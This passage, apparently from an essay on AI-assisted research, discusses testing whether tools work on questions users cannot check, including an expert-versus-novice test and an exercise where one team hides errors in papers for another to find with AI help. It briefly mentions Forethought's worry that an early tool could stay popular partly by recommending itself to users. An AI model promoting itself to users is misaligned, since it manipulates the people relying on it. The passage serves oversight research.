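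These methods all assume that what works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones, and nobody can test this directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose a partial test that uses problems experts can judge but novices can't. If a method helps novices reach the experts' answers, it has worked on problems its users couldn't check themselves. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error the second team misses.

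People also need to know which tools to trust. Forethought warns that an early tool could stay popular after better ones appear, partly because it recommends itself to users. Organisations that can't afford to build such tools could evaluate them instead, which may be cheaper. Developers could also publish records that let outsiders inspect how a tool reached its answers.

Some of this work should start early because faster AI won't speed it up much. Forethought's examples include collecting people's judgments about which decisions were wise and recording how researchers discuss their work.
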